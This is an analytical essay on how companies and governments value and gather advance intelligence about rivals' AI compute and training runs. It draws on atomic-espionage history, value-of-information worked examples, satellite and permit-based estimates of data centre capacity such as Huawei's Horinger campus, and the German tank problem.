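# The strategic value of advance intelligence about rivals' AI training runs and compute plans

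## What advance knowledge of a rival's AI programme is, and how to value it

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep many of their plans secret, and competitors and foreign governments try to find them out. Most of what they look for is industrial, such as how many specialised chips a rival has ordered, when its data centres will start to draw power, when it will begin training its next model and what that model will be able to do. Advance intelligence is knowledge of this sort that an outsider holds before the rival makes it public. Its value is less clear than the effort to get it might suggest. A company that knew a rival's chip orders, construction schedule and the start date of its next large training run might bring forward a release or order more chips of its own. A government that expected a rival to have a model skilled at breaking into computers by the spring could spend the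 winter repairing its networks. But if the company or government would have done the same things without the intelligence, it was worth nothing, however hard it was to get.

A few terms recur. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which an AI model is produced. Its size is a count of arithmetic operations: one operation, say a multiplication, is one FLOP (for "floating-point operation"), and a large run takes more than 10²⁵ of them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, that is, into units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. The terms fit together by multiplication. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents, working at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform

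100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates therefore knows roughly how large the run can be.

Rivals care about compute because AI developers spend so much on it and gain so much from it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likens it to oil and steel in earlier conflicts. Its *Compute is a Strategic Resource* cites press reporting that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Models trained with more compute have also scored better on tests of reasoning and mathematics, a correlation that has held for over a decade. IAPS concedes that nobody knows whether it will continue. As long as it does, the number of chips a rival has gives some indication of what it will be able to do.

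### Existence, scale and method

An outsider can know that a secret programme exists, or how large it is and when it will deliver, or how its builders do the work. The atomic projects of the 1940s, which historians can now study from both sides, show how much these kinds of knowledge differ.

News that a rival is going ahead can prompt a government to act. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb to Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet atomic project. According to the historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Beria did nothing with the recommendation until President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build such a bomb. Stalin signed the decrees within about four weeks. Moscow didn't need a spy to learn of the American decision, since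 it was in the *New York Times*. Yet Moscow had earlier failed to act on a much more detailed secret. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, in which British government physicists concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. The German army was advancing on Moscow at the time, and Beria suspected that his British agents' material was too good to be true.

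After 1945, American officials assumed the Soviet Union was the state to watch, but they did not know the scale of its bomb programme or when it would succeed. Much diplomacy and military planning depended on the date of the first Soviet bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the guesses. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, said the Soviets would need about ten years. He said five to twenty years in October and fifteen to twenty in November. In September 1948 the CIA put the probable date at mid-1953 and the earliest at mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

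According to Gordin, part of the trouble was that forecasters seldom specified which event they were dating. They could have meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile, or a bomb that could reach an American city. The estimate could therefore stay at "five years" from 1945 to 1949. A date for a rival's AI is just as ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether it refers to the start of training, the end of training, the first use inside the company, or the public release.

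The small American section that followed the Soviet atomic project after the war learned to ask better questions. CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a recollection of that work, describes evaluations in man-days, truckloads and cubic yards, which required the section's scientists to find the crucial bottlenecks. Estimates of an AI programme use chips, megawatts and construction dates in the same way.

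The atomic spies are famous for passing on knowledge of method. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked in New York and then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the theory of gaseous diffusion, the process that the plant at Oak Ridge used to separate the fissile isotope uranium-235. He also gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and warned it of plutonium's spontaneous fission, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, handed over sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses. Ted Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, supplied a second account of the bomb design, which mattered to people who feared an American deception. The spies' information also showed which approaches to avoid. The United States had built three uranium-235 plants, each using a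 different process, because nobody could tell in advance which would work best. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the US Congress, pointed out that Fuchs knew which process had worked best.

The American government published a good part of the rest. The Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project, came out days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945 and described which methods of making fissile material had succeeded and roughly how they worked. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist. Their translators read it with great care. The Russian edition contains a sentence that American editors had cut from the later Princeton edition, about an unforeseen effect that nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

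Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project run from nothing to about three years, and each rests more on informed judgement than on calculation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the saving at 18 months at least, reasoning that the American project would have been that much further along had it known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which makes the gain two or three years. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though the data certainly reduced their uncertainty. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the saving is very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid all the work independently.

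Espionage left the Soviet Union with most of the work of building a bomb. Most of that work is making the fissile material, as Wellerstein notes, and the Soviet Union had to work out most of this for itself. In August 1945 it did not know where its uranium would come from. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that official figures for 1951 show over 600,000 people in the project, including some 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospecting and mining at home, and over 200,000 in construction. The first production reactor broke down and stood idle for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had promised a bomb for 1947, so the first test was well behind the Soviet schedule even though it shocked Washington by coming so early. Kurchatov also estimated that a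 hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Soviet scientists found in a German town in 1945, had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That one find may have contributed a fair fraction of what the spies did.

Stolen methods can also be wrong. Fuchs passed on the early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet designers worked on a version of them until early 1954. Drawing on Russian archival research, Holloway concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that this material never gave them a workable design. The American physicist Hans Bethe had argued the same in 1952, reasoning that the American programme had been mistaken on every important point.

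The counterpart of Fuchs's papers in AI is a stolen model or training recipe, which is valuable for what the thief can then build and which computer security protects. Advance intelligence can improve only its holder's decisions and their timing, not what the holder can build, so it needs a different measure. The two are easily confused because one agent may deliver both. In 1945 Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July and yielded about 20 kilotons, so the forecast was close on the date but far too low on the yield. The report probably reached Stalin before he met Truman at Potsdam.

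Advance knowledge of the American atomic project seems to have changed very little in Moscow before Hiroshima. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov, who knew a great deal about the project, were asking for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he thinks Hiroshima came as a shock to Stalin. Stalin brought his attack on Japanese forces forward by 48 hours only after the bombing, and two weeks after it he made the atomic project the state's first priority.

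### What a report is worth

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a measure that fits such cases. The value of information is the expected result of deciding with a report minus the expected result of deciding without it. Where the results are losses, it is the amount by which the report lowers the expected loss:

value = (expected loss of the best single choice made without the report) − (expected loss when one makes the best choice after each possible report).

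"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a report would lead to the same choice whatever it contained, the two terms are equal and its value is zero, even if it is true, secret and skilfully obtained.

In an example with invented numbers, a government believes there is a 30% chance that a rival is about to start a decisive training run. If the run happens and the government is unprepared, it loses 50 arbitrary units. It can prepare by hardening its networks or speeding up its own programme. Preparing means losing 20 units whether or not the run happens but, if it works, prevents the whole 50-unit loss.

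| Report | Response | Expected loss | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 15 | – |
| Perfect | Always works | 6 | 9 |
| Right 80% of the time | Always works | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Perfect | Works 60% of the time | 12 | 3 |
| Right 80% of the time | Works 60% of the time | 15 | 0 |

Without a report, the government can respond at a guaranteed cost of 20 or do nothing and face an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it does better to do nothing. A perfect report lets it respond only when the run is really coming, which reduces its expected cost to 0.3 × 20 = 6. The report is therefore worth 15 − 6 = 9, which is the most any source could be worth to this government.

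Now let the report be right 80% of the time in either case: it gives warning of 80% of real runs, and it also gives a false warning in 20% of the cases where no run is coming. True warnings then have a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and false ones 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so a warning of either sort arrives with probability 0.38. Once it has arrived, the chance of a run is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. Doing nothing would now cost 0.63 × 50, about 31.6, and responding costs 20, so the government responds. If no warning comes, the chance of a run is only 0.06 ÷ 0.62, about 0.10, and it rightly stays put. Its expected loss is the cost of answering every warning plus the cost of the runs that the report missed:

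0.38 × 20 + 0.06 × 50 = 7.6 + 3 = 10.6.

The report is worth 15 − 10.6 = 4.4, less than half the value of a perfect report. False alarms (0.14 × 20 = 2.8) account for more of the shortfall than missed runs (0.06 × 30 = 1.8).

If the report is perfect again but the response works only 60% of the time, responding to a coming run costs 20 and still leaves a 40% chance of losing 50. The expected loss when a run is coming is then 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40, compared with 50 for not responding. The overall expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12, and the report is worth 3. That is two-thirds less than it is worth when the response always works, even though the intelligence is just as good.

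With both flaws together, a government that receives a warning again puts the chance of a run at about 0.63. Its expected loss is about 31.6 if it does nothing, as before, and 20 + 0.63 × 0.4 × 50, or about 32.6, if it responds. Ignoring the warning is therefore better. Since the government also does nothing when there is no warning, the report never changes its decision. Its expected loss stays at 15, and the report is worth nothing. If the government responded to every warning, its expected loss would rise to 15.4.

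Together, the two moderate flaws leave the warning with no value, because its value depends on crossing a threshold. A response that works 60% of the time averts 30 of the 50 on average, so it is worth its cost of 20 only when the chance of a run exceeds two-thirds. This warning does not raise the chance quite that far. A report that was right 83% of the time would, and it would be worth about 0.1. Near such a threshold, a slightly better source or a slightly more reliable response can make a previously worthless warning useful.

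A report's value also depends on what the government already believes. If the response always works, a perfect report is worth most, 12, to a government that puts the chance of a run at 0.4, where responding and waiting look equally good. It is worth 1.5 at 0.05 and 2 at 0.9. A government that is already nearly sure what a rival will do has little to gain from proof, even if it is wrong, because the calculation uses its own beliefs. An outside observer who knew better would value correcting that error far more highly.

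### When the rival knows

So far, the rival's decision to start its run has not depended on what the government knows. Theorists call such an opponent Nature. Leaving aside the cost of collecting it, information about Nature cannot have negative value for a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. In a contest, this is no longer guaranteed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that a player who moves second can lose by learning more about the first player's move, because the first player knows that the second will learn it and moves differently.

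A textbook model of two competing companies illustrates the loss. Both order computing capacity for the same market, where the price per unit is 12 minus their total capacity and costs are zero. If neither sees the other's order, each does best to order 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Suppose instead that the second company sees the first one's binding order before placing its own. If the first company does not know this, it still orders 4, the second does too, and the information is worth nothing. If the first company does know, it orders 6. The second company's best response is to order 3, so the price falls to 3, and the second earns 9 while the first earns 18. Being known to see the rival's order reduces the second company's earnings by 7, so it would pay for a way to prove that it was not looking.

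Sometimes information does harm only when there is too much of it. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which a player can buy a chance of seeing the opponent's move. In one of these games, a little information helps the buyer, but once information is cheap enough, the opponent chooses a safe option more and more often and the buyer's earnings fall. Some models of technology races find that the race can become more dangerous for everybody when competitors know each other's positions. There is still little general theory. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies mathematically the largest gain that better information can bring to a single decision-maker, and leaves the case of several players open as perhaps the most important question for future work.

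For a real programme, somebody has to produce the 80%, the 60% and even the 0.3 in the example. People must observe the rival's chips and building sites and turn those observations into a forecast of what the rival will have and when. Those who receive the forecast must decide what to do while there is still time, and then carry out the decision. Wartime codebreaking let commanders read an enemy's orders, but even that could come to nothing at this last stage. The rival may also notice and change its plans.

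## What can be observed of a rival's computing build-up, and how early

A large AI data centre is too big to hide easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, and any model trained there comes some months later. An outsider who spots the project early may therefore learn of the computing capacity two years before the model appears.

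The table lists the signs roughly in the order they appear. Its lead times are estimates that add about three months of training to construction and delivery times at particular sites, and they assume that training starts as soon as the building opens. A developer that trains its next model on chips it already owns produces none of the early signs, so someone who watches only building sites gets no warning of that model.

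| Sign | Rough lead over the finished model | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Financing and chip orders | 18–21 months in one reported case | Lenders and suppliers; journalists through leaks; states through agents and intercepts |
| Land and power permits | Up to 33 months | Anyone, where local governments publish them |
| Land clearing and construction | 15–27 months | Anyone with satellite images |
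| Cooling equipment and substations | 6–18 months | Anyone with sharp satellite images |
| Chip delivery | About 6 months | Seller, buyer and shipper; customs and export-control officials |
| Power draw | Up to 3 months | The grid company; analysts with recent images; states |
| Staff movements | Unclear | Colleagues and recruiters; states |
| Release | None | Everyone |

### From the order to the release

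In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That is 15 to 18 months after Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's information came from people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek had announced nothing. Huawei would have known earlier. But an order shows only what a developer intends to do, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make (TechNode, 2026). Orders are also not always the first sign of a build-up, as the press had been writing about the Ulanqab site since the summer.

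American builders need permits, and many local governments post them online. The research institute Epoch AI makes much use of air-quality permits to track data centres, as its *Methodology* explains. A data centre needs one because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. The permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Builders often install enough backup for peak demand, so the generators roughly indicate the size of the whole site, though the largest new sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Plans can also change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Other countries may not post permits online at all, which makes American companies easier to study than most of their foreign rivals.

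Construction follows a regular order: land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling equipment and substations. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show the clearing. Before the roof goes on, sharper images may show the planned layout of the computer racks.

Identifying what is being built is harder. In May 2024 a satellite image of Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed two fenced construction yards where Khazna would announce a 100-megawatt data centre five months later. In hindsight these were the first signs of the data centre, but at the time they could have been for many other kinds of project. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are much use for finding data centres without other leads. Epoch does find unannounced ones, but it usually starts with a lead. For instance,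 after the *New York Times* reported that some Amazon data centres were in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Once analysts have found a site, they can check the owner's claims. On 21 April 2025 Khazna stated that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026. A rival who believed the press releases would have expected the capacity more than a year too early.

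Building sites give less warning when a rival builds faster, and construction times vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the Chinese company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of a campus in Ulanqab in less than a year.

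Builders install cooling equipment and substations late, but these are the best visible guide to a site's size. When xAI claimed a gigawatt for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee, satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware. At the older Colossus site in Memphis, one substation resembled another that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts, so an analyst could infer that it would supply about as much. The utility later announced that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts.

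Chips arrive by lorry, and no satellite can identify them. Epoch assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. When the machines start up, the signs are small. Water vapour may hang above the cooling towers. Turning fans leave coloured smears in many satellite images because the satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart. Heat is another sign, and HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. Cars outside show only that staff are probably there. Senior researchers leaving one project for another would be more informative, but colleagues and recruiters are much better placed than satellite analysts to notice that.

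By the time a developer releases a model, it has already had the model for a while. Even then, the hardware may remain unknown. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch therefore estimates computing power from the cooling equipment. It looks first for the features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation. Analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the heat that one unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

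IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment).

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get a site's total power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 if the owner is a very large cloud company, such as Google or Amazon, and by 1.4 otherwise.

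Suppose a site has 11 cooling units, each able to remove 10 megawatts of heat, and a cooling overhead of 1.1. Its IT power is then 110 ÷ 1.1 = 100 megawatts. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, multiplying by 1.74 for the remaining overheads, as Epoch often does, gives 1,740 watts per chip, so the site holds about 57,500 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch makes this comparison in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed.

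Analysts seldom know which type of chip a data centre uses, so they infer it from estimates of which chips each company owned three months before the building opened. The type matters because two sites with the same power can differ greatly in computing. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. At that ratio, a Chinese data centre using Huawei's chips would get 40% as much computing from the same electricity as one using Nvidia's newest.

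Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity may be as much as twice or half what its model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. For seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, compared with about 212 calculated from the water flow in a permit document. Where Epoch could compare the model's results with another estimate, they were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch used the reference data to tune the model. Epoch says that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. For the hypothetical site above, that gives a range of 103,000 to 201,000 H100-equivalents, not counting any error about the chips.

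Misreading an image can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips yet have no obvious fans outside. Epoch therefore prefers to combine sources. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

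Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch often cannot name the users of the sites it has recorded, because the companies keep their rental agreements secret. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This uncertainty makes ByteDance's next model harder to forecast.

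### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Ben Cottier of Epoch applied the method to a rival state's hardware in a report published on 6 November 2026. Its subject is a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which Huawei owns and fills with its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the history that the images and other sources support:

| Date | Observation or forecast | H100-equivalents |
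|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans turn at Building 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turn at Building 4 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turn at Building 5 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Building 2 opens (forecast) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Building 6 opens (forecast) | 141,000 |

Land clearing was visible 20 months before the first building was working and 34 months before the site reached its August total. The later stages are harder to time. In February 2025 Buildings 1 and 4 both looked nearly finished, though Building 4 lacked several cooling towers. Building 1 was running by June. Building 4 had its towers by March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was rising from the towers, so Epoch did not count it until May. An analyst who expected the two buildings to open together would have been wrong by almost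 a year.

Epoch estimated the site's IT power at 170 megawatts for August 2026. According to Xataka, that total represents about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C has 76% of the speed of an H100, so the 910Cs alone are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Epoch also estimated 286 megawatts for the four buildings expected by the end of the year. It compared that figure with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts.

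Epoch's calculation also uses a figure that doesn't come from images. It multiplies the capacity of the buildings by 76%, the reported share of racks in the district that hold equipment. (The match with the chip's relative speed is a coincidence.) For the 286 megawatts, this gives about 217, almost exactly Epoch's forecast for December. If the halls were full, Huawei would have nearly a third more computing there than Epoch estimates, but the buildings would look the same from outside.

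The forecasts depend on local paperwork and past construction times. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing in September 2026, and Epoch allowed three more months to install the servers. For Building 6, Epoch averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings took and the 550 days it estimates for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu.

The Horinger campus has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even if that figure is wrong by a factor of two, a government can conclude that Horinger does not rival the largest American site. It cannot estimate China's total capacity from this comparison. Epoch's figure for the Ulanqab site that ByteDance may use is 50% higher than its August figure for Horinger, and there may be other sites that nobody has found.

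### The German tank problem

Estimating an enemy's output from small physical details has a precedent in the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how a group at the American Embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. The group started with tyres and then moved on to tanks, whose serial numbers it also found in captured log books and repair records.

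Suppose that an army has captured four tanks, numbered 14, 27, 45 and 60, from a series that starts at 1. How many has the enemy built? There must be at least 60. Below 60 there are 56 numbers that the army has not seen, and they lie in four gaps: 13 below the lowest number, then 12, 17 and 14. The average gap is 14. If the gap above the highest number is about as long as the average gap below it, the enemy has built about 60 + 14 = 74 tanks. In general, if k captured tanks have m as their highest number, the average gap is (m − k)/k, which equals m/k − 1, and the estimate of the total is

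N ≈ m + m/k − 1.

With m = 60 and k = 4 this again gives 60 + 15 − 1 = 74. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains that once m and k are known, the other three numbers add nothing to the estimate. An estimate from four tanks is still very uncertain. If the enemy had built 125, the highest number among four random captures would be 60 or less about one time in twenty.

After the war, Allied analysts could compare the estimates with German records.

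| Monthly output | Conventional intelligence | Estimate from markings | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| Tanks, June 1940 to September 1942 | about 1,400 | 246 | 245 |
| Tyres, early 1943 | 900,000–1,200,000 | 175,500 | 186,100 |
| Panther tanks, February 1944 | – | 270 | 276 |

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* gives the June 1940 figures. That month's estimate was almost 40% too high, so the longer average from Statistical Consultants Ltd must look so accurate partly because some of the monthly errors cancelled out. German records give the tyre figure as an average for the whole of 1943.

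Conventional intelligence did badly because it had too many reports and no way to choose among them. Ruggles and Brodie recall that analysts could find a report to support any output figure they liked for a given factory, so they fell back on what seemed reasonable, which after Germany's quick victories in Poland and France meant very large numbers. The accepted figure for tank production in 1942 was about 18,000, while the estimate from the markings was 3,400.

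The method worked because German manufacturers numbered their products to trace defects and order spare parts. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) state in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* that the formula assumes consecutive numbers from 1. Tank chassis numbers did not fit this assumption. Makers received blocks of a hundred numbers and often left the end of a block unused. Of the sampled Mark I tanks, 37% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and 18% in the last. The analysts used this unevenness to estimate how many numbers had no tank. Gearbox numbers were far better for the purpose because, as *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) points out, they ran in an unbroken sequence. One or two newly captured tanks were enough to update the estimate.

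The famous estimates of German arms production came very late for advance intelligence. The group that made them did not exist until 1943, so its figure for June 1940 was at least two and a half years late. The group later became much faster. By January 1945 it knew how many Panther tanks Germany had made the previous November, and its estimates of V-2 rocket production ran only about two weeks behind.

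Chips have serial numbers too, but a rival's chips sit in its own racks, where outsiders can't collect a random sample of them. Armed forces have also learned from the episode and now take countermeasures so that captured serial numbers reveal less, according to *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022).

The estimate of Panther production is a closer parallel to Epoch's work. Just before the Normandy landings, the Western Allies had two of these tanks to examine. Each ran on 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and every tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. On the newer tank, the highest number from one manufacturer was 77 and the average gap between its numbers was about 3, which implied that it had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce, so the analysts could work out how many Panthers Germany could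 equip each month. They warned the Allies to expect more than they had planned for. Epoch likewise counts a component that the rival cannot do without and uses makers' specifications to work out how much it can support. Both methods measure capacity, so analysts have to assume that the rival uses it.

That assumption failed for the V-1 flying bomb. The markings showed production of its parts rising sharply, but the launch rate did not match. The analysts learned only later that a shortage of sheet metal had held up assembly. A count of Huawei's processors could mislead in the same way, because an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026. Even a good count of finished chips would not show where they went. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its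 chip-ownership data assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

### What buildings do not show

A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Huawei chips for inference (running finished models), and had no plans to train on them when TechNode reported the order. By Epoch's figures for Horinger, each chip of this type has about half the computing power of an H100, so the order equals about 78,000 H100s. An analyst who saw only the building and assumed a 100-day training run in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% of peak speed, would predict a model trained with roughly 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek had not planned such a run, though its plans could change.

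Images do not reveal when a training run begins either. The fans turn for any heavy computation, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts cannot determine their speed. The grid company's meters would give a better idea of the load, but would not show what it is for. The start date may matter more than the exact number of chips to a company deciding whether to bring forward a release, or to a government deciding when to have its networks ready.

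A rival's research is harder to observe than its buildings. Two developers with identical buildings may train very different models because one has better methods or data, which is partly why it is hard to turn a chip count into a forecast. Knowledge of those methods and data is held by the staff and on the company's computers, so a state needs human sources, intercepted communications or access to those computers to obtain it.

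The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the intelligence agencies work with the Energy and Commerce Departments and White House staff to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also recommended regular assessments of how far the national-security establishments of competitors and adversaries had adopted AI. How much the agencies have learned is secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a public attempt to add up the country's chips, could only express hope that the American government already had a credible estimate.

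## From a rival's computing power to a forecast of its AI

An analyst who has counted a rival's chips must still estimate how much computation the rival can put into its next training run, and what a model trained with that much computation will be able to do. The first estimate comes from multiplying uncertain inputs, so the analyst can at least calculate how wrong it may be. Most of the surprises have come from estimating what the model will be able to do.

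### The size of the run

A developer rarely gives all its chips to one training run, so the multiplication needs a factor for the share that it does give:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × share used for training × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. Suppose that a rival has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that they reach 40% of it. If the rival gives half of them to a new model for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the run comes to

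100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 0.5 × 7.776 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An outsider can look up a chip's speed but has to estimate everything else. Plausible ranges might be these:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| Share used for training | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% | 1.67 |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 | 2 |

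The estimate for the run ranges from 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with every input at its lowest to 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with every input at its highest, which is about 53 times as large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 53-fold increase takes about two and a half years.

It would be bad luck for all four errors to point the same way. If they are independent, an analyst can combine them as one combines any independent errors, by adding squares and taking the root. Because the inputs multiply, this has to be done with their logarithms:

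√((ln 4)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 1.67)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.14, and e^2.14 ≈ 8.5.

The likely range is then 8.5-fold, from about 4 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is equivalent to 1.3 years of growth. Real errors are not quite independent. A developer with fewer chips than the analyst thinks may devote a larger share of them to the run and train for longer, which partly cancels the errors. But an analyst who thinks a site is used for training when it actually answers users' questions will get the share wrong by more than any range in the table allows.

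In the same calculation, learning the exact number of chips would shrink the range from 8.5-fold to 5.1-fold, which is still a year of growth. Learning the exact share would help just as much, and learning both would cut the range to 2.4-fold, or about half a year of growth. Satellite images help estimate the number of chips but not the share.

A reasonable margin of error for a foreign rival's chip count is a factor of two in either direction, given how uncertain the figures are even for American companies that publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. The range for SpaceXAI, which owns the Colossus sites, is narrower,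 at 551,000 to 700,000. An estimate of a country's total compute can't replace an estimate for a particular company, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that even OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

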